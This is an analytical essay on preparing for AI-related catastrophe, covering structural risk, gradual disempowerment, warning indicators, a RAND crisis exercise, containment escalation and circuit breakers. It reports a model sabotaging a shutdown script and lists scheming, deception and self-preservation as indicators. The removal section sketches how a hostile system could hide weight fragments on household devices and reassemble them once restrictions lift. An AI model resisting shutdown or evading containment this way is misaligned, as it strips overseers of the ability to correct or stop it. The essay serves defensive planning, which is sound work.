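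The cause remains in dispute. CME, which runs the exchange where E-Minis trade, objected that the fund company's orders were a legitimate way to limit losses and made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. If his orders contributed, a deliberate act helped start a systemic event that he didn't intend, since he was trying to profit from small price movements and had no reason to want a crash on that scale.

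People had foreseen crashes like the one in 2010. After the stock market crash of 1987, investigators partly blamed programs that sold automatically as prices fell. The 2010 crash is strong evidence that simple programs can together cause harm that none of their owners intended, but weak evidence about how severe such harm could become, since most prices recovered within half an hour.

### Risk without a faulty part

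Equipment failed at Three Mile Island, and at least one trading program was badly designed for market conditions on May 6, 2010. Harm can also arise when every machine works and every person behaves sensibly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk, and distinguish it from misuse and from accidents, where an AI system behaves in a way no one intended.

The main illustration is the European railway system in 1914. Railway timetables were so interlocked that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the railways worked as planned and most governments thought they were defending themselves. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

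AI could put a similar pressure on governments that have nuclear weapons. A country can deter attack if its enemies know that enough of its missiles would survive to strike back. If AI made it easy to locate hidden missiles and submarines, a government might fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its own. The resulting war might involve no autonomous weapons, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

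They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it is more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. In a structural case, changing one person's behaviour leaves the danger roughly unchanged, because someone else in the same position would face the same pressure. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that the categories overlap, since the Uber crash had structural causes too. It also warns that a definition that requires structural causes to be "especially important" has vague boundaries. The category is therefore more useful for finding places to intervene than for classifying incidents.

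### Harm that accumulates

Structural pressure can build for years without any event as clear as a market crash. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse. She contrasts this with the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI system causes the catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event.

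Harm also spreads differently in the decisive and accumulative cases. In the decisive case, it starts from one system that can reach almost everything and becomes harder to stop with each gain in resources. Accumulative harm starts in many places and spreads along particular links, such as those between a labour market and an election. Society may partly recover from each disruption but become less able to recover from the next.

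Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of its risks:

- **M**anipulation: personalised propaganda and convincing fake recordings make rational public debate almost impossible.
- **I**nsecurity: criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can no longer tell whether a document or a message from a friend is genuine.
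- **S**urveillance and the erosion of **T**rust: democracies adopt methods of mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves because someone might be watching.
- **E**conomic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The global economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
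- **R**ights infringement: automated profiling leads to discrimination that its victims cannot effectively challenge.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that manipulation had already weakened, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because the public no longer trusts official information. Minor errors in AI systems become serious amid the disruption and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

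The trigger in this scenario is a coordinated attack, so preparing for hostile AI and preparing for unforeseen systemic consequences overlap. The same cyberattack might have caused only brief disruption in a healthier society. Planners could reduce the harm by stopping the attack or by repairing the conditions that made it so destructive, but the scenario doesn't show which would take fewer resources.

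Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread worldwide, but not that recovery would be impossible, since most economies did recover. The evidence therefore supports a risk of global emergency better than a risk of permanent collapse.

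Kasirzadeh also answers the complaint that accumulating risks are too complex to predict. She argues that they call for better monitoring. But the scenario is an illustration with no probabilities attached, and she suggests testing it with simulations.

### Gradual disempowerment

The accumulative hypothesis still ends with a triggering event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without such an event, and without any AI system seeking power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and the product of many agents.

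Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human work and thought to function. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of the economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI systems can do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, less income will go to workers unless someone redistributes it. Firms that insist on close human supervision will lose business to firms that do not.

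Governments also depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI-run police and armies would remove another limit on governments, because human soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

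Culture has a similar limit. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them. If AI systems create and pass on more and more of what people read and watch, harmful ideas could keep spreading even as they damage the people exposed to them.

The outcome could be milder or more severe. In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in what happens. In the more severe form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. Only the severe form threatens survival, but the milder form could lead to it because people with no influence cannot protect their comfort.

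The outcome depends heavily on whether people would correct the problem when they saw it. Governments regulate markets, for example, and voters can replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that correcting one system can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on wages, but their income comes from a government that no longer depends on them. This is a difficulty with redistribution, but it does not show that correction must fail. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the links between these systems do not inherently favour or harm human interests, so an electorate that still has power could use those links to protect that power.

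Another doubt is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners should keep both the profits and the control. A small group of people might then become extremely powerful, which would be bad for everyone else but would not disempower humanity as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work may be too fast and complex for anyone to supervise, and that a set of systems can drift away from human interests while each one follows its instructions. They are vaguer about how alert, wealthy owners with capable AI advisers would lose control, and this is the weakest part of the argument for complete disempowerment. Whether the owners kept control would make little difference to most people, who would have lost their influence either way.

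In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for leaving out resistance. In his view, their scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, fight over AI and change its course. He also expects forecasts to influence events, as a rumour that a bank is failing can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. Merton's list included the opposite case, in which making a prediction stops it from coming true.

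The criticism is fair about emphasis, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. The criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but not that the future is safer. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, another consequence that no AI developer intended.

People can also give up a task without giving up power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly allows that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. It is hard to know when delegation has gone too far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the change may begin with teams of people and AI assistants, which could outcompete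 people working alone even if the teams' output no longer reflected human values. Since people would still be on these teams, job statistics might not show the change.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to fit into emergency planning because it has no clear beginning. A capacity that operators activate once an event has started is of little use if no one can tell that it has started. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the share of popular culture still created by people. A rise in AI decision-making would show that people were delegating more, but not whether they could reverse it. To find that out, an organisation would have to take a task back from its AI systems for a while and see whether its staff could still do it.

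## What preparing for hostile AI involves

A plan for hostile AI has to cover every stage of an incident. Someone must notice that a system is working against human control, find out what is responsible, cut the system off from the computers, networks and power it needs, remove it, and repair the damage. The system could interfere at any stage, for example by behaving well while people are watching or by hiding copies of itself before a shutdown.

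### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies watch for surprise attacks by listing what an enemy would probably do first, such as moving troops towards a border, and then checking whether it is happening. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI systems for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behaviour that would in theory suggest an approaching loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

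- Scheming: a system secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend while appearing to share theirs.
- Manipulation: it finds and exploits vulnerable people, or coordinates with other AI systems to get round human control.
- Deception: it systematically leads people to believe things that are false.
- Self-preserving behaviour: it avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: it obtains permissions, data or human help that no one has allowed it.
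- Goal misgeneralisation: it competently pursues an unintended goal that looked like the right one during training.
- Model and behaviour drift: it gradually loses the properties that made it safe.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, produced some of the clearest evidence of self-preserving behaviour. It gave models tasks in an isolated test environment and had a script shut the environment down partway through. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the script.

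Other evidence in the report is a much weaker sign of hostility. In discussing goal misgeneralisation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found security flaws in about 12% of the code. A system that writes insecure code may just be bad at programming. If officials treated such faults as warnings of hostile AI, they would get constant alarms and might learn to ignore them.

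The report also proposes six warning levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems people use, and at Level 3 these incidents form a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms. At Level 5, control has broken down, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is on a national scale.

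Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now, but they write that all seven indicators have appeared in deployed systems as well as in experiments, which rules out Level 1 by their own definitions. The levels also mix up where a behaviour occurs with how serious it is. An incident that starts in a laboratory test and spreads to another company, as the Hugging Face breach did, would fit part of the description of Level 4 even though no customer was using the system.

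They acknowledge that a warning might come too late. By Level 4 the system may already be in use everywhere and may act faster than people can respond. Governments would also depend heavily on AI developers to raise the alarm. Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators do little to check developers' monitoring, and that almost no one can monitor how people use openly released models after downloading them. They recommend shared detection criteria, tracking of large computing resources, and legal protection for whistleblowers, and say governments should consider making incident reports compulsory.

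### Attribution and the Robot Insurgency exercise

Even when an attack is obvious, officials may not know who or what is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American policy research organisation, built around this problem. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time.

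Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied widely, from only one official in the third group to all officials in the fourth.

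The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future and had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response although no one knew who was responsible.

The second turn took place a week later. Investigators had confirmed that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and no one knew what they wanted.

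In the first turn, the players favoured very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading.

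The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. If it wrongly blamed China for an AI system's attack, it might also start a war with the country whose help it needed most.

The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. They suggested strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

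Players also asked for three main things they thought the country lacked. The first was a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, trace its origin and find ways to counter it. Some players thought this would require a partnership with AI laboratories, because most of the relevant experts work for private companies. The second was infrastructure that could survive the attack, including backup systems for finance, food and health care. The third was a separate, secure way for officials to communicate, since players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks.

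The third request was for a response plan written before the crisis. Players in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of essential sectors. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines. In two runs, the idea raised concerns about security and civil rights, since whoever controls such a switch has power over the machine's owner.

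Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but neither reached a consensus. Some players thought civilians should help, even by destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes might wreck equipment that the response depended on. This disagreement suggests that officials should settle the question before an emergency.

The exercise's designers withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and told the players to consider who it was, so attribution was almost certain to look important. The exercise therefore can't show how often a real attack would be hard to trace. The split between the preferred responses is more informative, since it came from the players' own judgements about China, terrorists and AI systems. The exercise also shows what experienced people would want in a crisis, but not whether it would help. Smith and colleagues planned further runs that would be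 a better test, because players might be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure.

### The escalation ladder

Containing a hostile AI system starts with identifying what it needs to keep operating. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power supplies. He orders them roughly by how much shutting each one down would harm people, and shutting off power would do the most harm.

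His escalation ladder, a planned series of increasingly severe responses, has three classes.

| Class | Extent of the response | Steps against a hostile system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre or similar facility | Monitor more closely, isolate the affected system, use another AI system to counter it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on essential infrastructure | Split or shut down networks, deny access to computing, disable robots, coordinate with other countries |
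| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of essential infrastructure | Cut power and stop production, accepting catastrophic harm to prevent something worse |

Gruetzemacher takes the idea of a ladder from nuclear strategy, where each step signals resolve to a rival government. Against an AI system, the ladder mainly keeps the response proportionate and ensures that more senior people authorise more damaging steps. Responders stay on each step until they have verified that the threat is gone.

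The right step depends on how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. A very capable system that has only just escaped is most vulnerable in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", before it sets up copies and backups elsewhere. A swarm of weaker agents can be hard to remove because it runs on so many machines, including people's home computers. The worst case is a capable system that has spread widely and prepared for attempts to contain it.

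The steps may be less gradual than they appear in the table. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents that require closing two or three data centres, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. Responders could therefore go straight from a local problem to one that requires national restrictions. Class 1 measures also work only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, which may not be true of a system on millions of household devices. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

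Gruetzemacher suggests that each class of response should become available when the damage from the incident is about equal to the damage the response would cause. Planners who applied this rule to damage already done would often act too late. A capable system that escaped an hour ago may have done almost no harm, but stopping it at that point would cause less damage than stopping it later.

A better test compares the cost of acting with the harm still to come. Let *C* be the harm that a containment measure would do, *H* the further harm that the incident would cause without it, *q* the chance that the measure would prevent that harm, and *v* the chance that responders have identified the emergency correctly. The measure is worthwhile on average if

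*v* × *q* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that shutting down part of a country's networks would cost $200 billion and has a 50% chance of working. If responders are certain that a hostile system is loose, they should act when they expect it to do more than $400 billion of further damage. If they are only 25% sure, the threshold rises to $1.6 trillion. When a hostile system really is loose, better attribution makes responders more certain of it, which lowers the threshold. Preparing hospitals and food suppliers for a shutdown reduces the cost of one, so leaders can act sooner.

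Class 2 measures would have an enormous *C*. Gruetzemacher expects them to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose control permanently, and would require very strong verification and approval at the highest political level. He admits that responders may not be able to verify such an emergency quickly, so leaders might have less information when deciding on these measures than when deciding on less drastic ones.

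### Three last-resort options

Countering a hostile AI that had already spread around the world would require a global response. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He chose options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He left out cutting power to particular data centres and splitting up networks, so his findings cover only the most drastic responses. Vermeer also told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" when they discuss how humans could respond.

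#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. The strongest pulses reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But buildings weaken the pulse, and one with metal siding and no windows would reduce its strength about tenfold. Large data centres might therefore survive a pulse that disables the power grid, whose long wires are exposed.

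The number of weapons is also a problem. Each explosion would produce a field above 75% of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The pulse would be worthwhile only if it damaged the AI system more than it damaged people's ability to fight it. A system with protected robots or backup copies might recover while people had no power or communications. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better where responders know their targets.

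#### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop copies of a hostile AI system from spreading and coordinating. One method would be to disrupt routing, in which roughly 200,000 separately run networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the large companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew this information at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. However, most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI system might find other routes.

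The domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States, run its 13 main servers, known as root servers. But many other computers keep copies of the necessary records, so most lookups might keep working for about a day. More importantly, an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly, because names exist only for people's convenience.

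Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to evade but also harder to do. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government.

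A shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure. If it worked, it would contain the AI system without removing it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

#### Specialised AI tools

Vermeer considers two kinds of AI tool, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power that the hostile system needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the hostile system and delete it.

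Both would have to break into computers and adapt as the hostile system fought back. A hunter/killer under tight human control might be too constrained to win, but giving it enough freedom to win might create a second emergency. The hunter/killer could have one important advantage, however, because governments could give it whole data centres while the hostile system had to steal its computing power.

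Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he stresses that they are speculative. He finds that current technical tools probably can't reliably or effectively stop a system that has already spread worldwide. He recommends arranging coordinated local and national responses in advance, and concludes that prevention is essential.

Vermeer's assessment is preliminary, and no one has tested any of the options on a hostile system. It is mainly useful for showing that people shouldn't assume they could easily shut such a system down. The literature also comes from a small group of connected researchers, so their agreement should carry less weight than agreement between independent groups. Vermeer helped write the report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, and Gruetzemacher, who builds on Vermeer's work, was a reviewer of his assessment.

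### Removing the system

A contained system may still exist, and it can start again if responders reconnect the networks and restore the power before removing it. Gruetzemacher warns that the danger may then be almost as great as before. The next attempt could be worse because the system may have learned how people respond, and people would have used up supplies and perhaps some of their willingness to endure another shutdown.

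Gruetzemacher gives an example of how a system could prepare for this. Before responders contain it, the system splits up its weights and hides the pieces on ordinary people's devices. It also leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the program finds reports that officials are lifting restrictions, it reassembles the model and gives it instructions written before the shutdown. Gruetzemacher admits that the reassembled model would need a lot of computation and might run extremely slowly.

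Even a very thorough search might miss something. Suppose a system has left 500 complete copies, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Pieces of a single copy would be easier to deal with, since destroying a few might make the rest useless, but a careful system would store spare pieces. Leftover access can also let a system return without a hidden copy, as when agents got back into OpenAI's download service after the Hugging Face breach.

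A system still running inside a contained network might also deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it. Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer tools could be more useful during removal than during containment, because they work too slowly to stop an attack but could search for what remains. Responders could also leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, or replace the affected networks and computers. He considers replacement safest but expects governments to choose it only after damage close to an existential catastrophe.

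### Recovery

Recovery must address harm caused by both the AI system and the response to it. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for even a few days could badly disrupt supply chains, and that the damage would grow each day the search for hidden copies of the AI continued. He suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" so that engineers can inspect them before returning them to normal use.

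Gruetzemacher judges a recovery by whether it preserves constitutional government and people's freedom to change course later, as well as by its speed. If a government restored electricity quickly but kept its emergency powers, or rebuilt every service around one company's AI system, people might have fewer options in the next emergency.

Preparing for recovery also affects decisions during containment. A president who knows that hospitals have fuel and towns have food is more likely to order a necessary shutdown. Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He reports, however, that no state has acted on this research.

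### Hardening infrastructure with physical limits

Hardening means protecting essential systems in ways that do not depend on outwitting the AI, to make an irreversible loss of control less likely. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a system far more intelligent than humans would be subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics.

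Encryption is a good example. A 256-bit key, a secret number used to lock data, has about 10^77 possible values. A machine that tried 10^30 of them every second would need more than 10^39 years to try them all, however intelligent it was. But no one has proved that modern encryption can't be broken by a mathematical shortcut, and an attacker could steal the key instead of guessing it.

Gruetzemacher applies this approach to robots. Each robot would stop working unless a facility under human control regularly renewed its cryptographic authorisation, and its hardware would enforce this so that software could not override it. Such measures are meant to block the methods of attack that would certainly succeed, leaving a hostile system with ones that might fail or reveal it, such as persuading people to help.

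Defenders can make persuasion less reliable by requiring several people to agree. If a system had a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, and each guard decided independently, its chance of persuading all five would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. But the guards' decisions may not be independent, since a single forged order from their commander could deceive all of them.

The commentary *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that human attackers have already defeated many of the proposed safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, infected machines with no internet connection. Shielded rooms and encryption fail if an attacker tricks someone with access into helping. The commentary also argues that hardening takes years, which may be too long if AI improves quickly, and that there are far too many weapons, vehicles and water supplies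 to protect. A superintelligent system might also invent a weapon no one had prepared for.

These are good reasons to doubt that hardening could protect the whole world from a superintelligent system, but they are weaker objections to protecting particular controls. Stuxnet reached isolated machines because people carried files to them, and stricter handling of those files would have made infection harder. A physical shutdown switch at a power station could be useful against today's systems even if a future one could get round it. Another reason for further work, according to the commentary, is that hardening would protect against a dangerous AI system regardless of who built it.

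A deeper disagreement is whether human defences could work at all. The essay *Option control* describes the hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. No one can test this yet, but if it is true, hardening may only delay a takeover. If it is false, physical safeguards could make even a system that wanted to take over unlikely to succeed.

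### National plans

Governments have begun to treat loss of control over AI as a possible emergency, but writing a plan to contain a hostile system is much harder. Somani and colleagues found in 2025 that governments lacked a common framework for analysing and responding to loss of control. A usable plan would specify who can order each escalating step, what evidence they need, and how to reverse it.

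Players in the Robot Insurgency exercise thought the US government had neither worked out such a plan nor built the means to carry it out. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, listed loss of control among the incidents the Department of Energy might have to evaluate. Evaluation would help with warning signs but would not give anyone the authority or equipment to respond. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for helping the country withstand disasters, but Gruetzemacher notes that the public cannot tell whether the department's plans could cope with a nationwide loss of infrastructure.

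China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in 2025, includes AI safety in a general framework for many kinds of disaster. The plan gives officials an existing chain of command, but it is not a procedure for finding and removing a hostile AI system.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had also announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit in September. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise wanted such a back channel, so that officials would already know whom to call and have some shared understanding of the danger. The channel could help most in the first hours of an attack, when each government might suspect the other, but only if each believed what the other said about the cause.

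## What preparing for unforeseen consequences involves

Planners preparing for hostile AI can start from what the AI system needs, such as computers, networks and power, but they have no such starting point for an unforeseen systemic consequence. Helm (2018) points out in *Managing Extraordinary Risks* that ordinary risk management requires people to know in advance that a risk exists, whether from analysis, past experience or evidence of a specific threat. They also have to know how the harm would spread, which in complex systems depends on factors that are hard to predict, such as how communities and organisations react to one another.

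Some measures work even when no one has foreseen the specific failure. Circuit breakers interrupt a failure as it spreads, and monitoring can detect harm that builds up slowly. Slack and diversity limit how much a single failure disrupts, and the capacity to recover and adapt shortens the disruption.

### Anticipation and resilience

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting particular dangers and acting before they occur. Resilience means being able to cope with dangers once they appear, and learning from them. His chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience* gives examples from medicine. A government that bans a drug is anticipating harm, while an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases makes society more resilient.

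Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy because the future is so uncertain. Anticipation is better only if people know what will happen, when, how and on what scale, and then act on that knowledge.

Suppose, with invented figures, that planners can imagine 200 ways in which AI systems might disrupt a country, and that preventing each one would cost $10 million. Five will happen, and each will do $400 million of damage. Preventing all 200 would cost $2 billion, as much as the damage itself. If the planners instead spent $500 million on a general capacity to recover, and this reduced the damage from any disruption by 40%, the total cost, including the remaining damage, would be $1.7 billion. But if they knew which five disruptions were coming, they could prevent them all for $50 million.

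Wildavsky had made a similar case in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* that he wrote four days after the Three Mile Island accident. He argued that people make a technology safer by finding and correcting its mistakes. A rule against trying anything not yet proved harmless would have stopped the steam engine. Money spent on dangers that never arise also can't be used to respond to the ones that do. But he did not want to leave everything to resilience, because this would overload people's ability to respond. He favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous events and dealing with the rest as they came.

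People can learn from a mistake only if they notice it and survive it. Chemists took more than 40 years to discover that CFCs could destroy ozone, and people could not try again after permanently losing control of AI. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, so his argument is strongest for disruptions that are frequent, visible and limited.

Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, argues that risk analysis suits unknown and systemic threats about as well as resilience does. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, neither approach is possible if people know nothing about a threat, but this is rare. During the Black Death, Venetians did not know about bacteria, but they knew something was spreading the disease. Similarly, AI planners may be unable to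 identify the next failure, but they can see which networks, markets and suppliers it could spread through, which is enough to decide where to put circuit breakers.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in a house cuts off the electricity when the current is too high. It responds only to the current, so it works whether the cause is a faulty kettle, a damaged cable or too many heaters. Gruetzemacher lists larger versions, including power grids that automatically disconnect sections when the supply frequency becomes abnormal and nuclear reactors that shut down rapidly when a reading leaves its safe range.

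The interruption has to be automatic because people may be too slow. Suppose an error starts in one system and the number of affected systems doubles every two seconds. After ten seconds, the error has reached 32 systems. If someone needs a minute to understand the alarm, the error will by then have reached about a billion systems, or more realistically every system connected to the first.

Stock markets offer some of the best evidence on how circuit breakers perform when people and programs can react to them. The United States introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987. Trading was not halted during the flash crash of 2010 because the rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones average, which fell about 9%. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7% and switched to the S&P 500. China adopted a different design in 2016.

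| | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous day's close | Rise or fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, since the previous day's close |
| 15-minute halt | At 7%, and again at 13%, but not after 3:25 p.m. | At 5% |
| Trading ends for the day | At 20% | At 7% |

The American 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On March 9 it stopped trading four minutes after the market opened. It took effect again on March 12 and 16, and shortly before 1 p.m. on March 18. The index fell further after the first three halts and closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12% on those days. On March 18 it closed down 5.2%, slightly above the level that had triggered the halt. It did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days.

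A working group of exchanges and trading firms later reviewed the halts and concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. The review is reasonable but modest evidence, since no one can observe how far prices would have fallen without the halts. A circuit breaker can interrupt selling that feeds on itself, but the halts could not remove the main reason for selling, which was the pandemic. Prices kept falling until March 23, when the US central bank announced large new measures to support lending.

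China's version lasted four days. On January 4, 2016, its first day in force, the index reached the 5% threshold shortly after 1 p.m. When trading resumed, the index reached 7% within a few minutes, and the market closed. On January 7, the index reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, after about 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

The narrow gap between the thresholds probably made matters worse. After a fall of 5%, shareholders knew that a further 2% would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell immediately. Their selling pushed the index closer to the 7% limit. Economists call this a magnet effect, and China's regulator acknowledged it when explaining the suspension. In the United States, the gap between the first halt and the end of trading is 13 percentage points, so shareholders have much less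 reason to hurry. Chinese shares were also more volatile, so 5% falls were too common to be a good sign of an emergency.

AI systems with information about a threshold might behave like the Chinese shareholders. A purchasing program instructed to avoid interruptions could place all its orders as soon as a halt looked likely. Anyone designing a circuit breaker for AI systems should therefore test it with systems that have access to the rules.

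### Circuit breakers for AI systems

Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers at three levels:

- In a single organisation or facility, they would include automatic shutdown switches, isolated environments for running AI systems, limits on how fast a system can make decisions, and points at which a person must approve the next step.
- At the national level, regulators could order emergency shutdowns of AI systems across several industries. Engineers would prepare networks in advance so that they could split them into sections, and the government could control who receives computing power.
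- At the global level, governments would agree beforehand on how to shut down systems in many countries at once and separate infrastructure that crosses borders.

The measures for single organisations are the most like a household circuit breaker. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for RAND, gives the example of an AI agent that mistakenly enters thousands of orders for a part when the company wanted one. If a rate limiter allows only 20 orders an hour and an employee checks them every hour, the company will have at most 20 orders to cancel. The limit works whatever caused the mistake, and equally well on a customer's or supplier's agent.

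Several of the national and global measures are closer to emergency powers. These take time to use, because someone must notice the problem, decide that it is serious enough and give an order. The steepest part of the flash crash lasted less than five minutes, so a regulator with the power to order a shutdown would probably have been too late. Such powers could still help with a failure that spreads over several hours or days.

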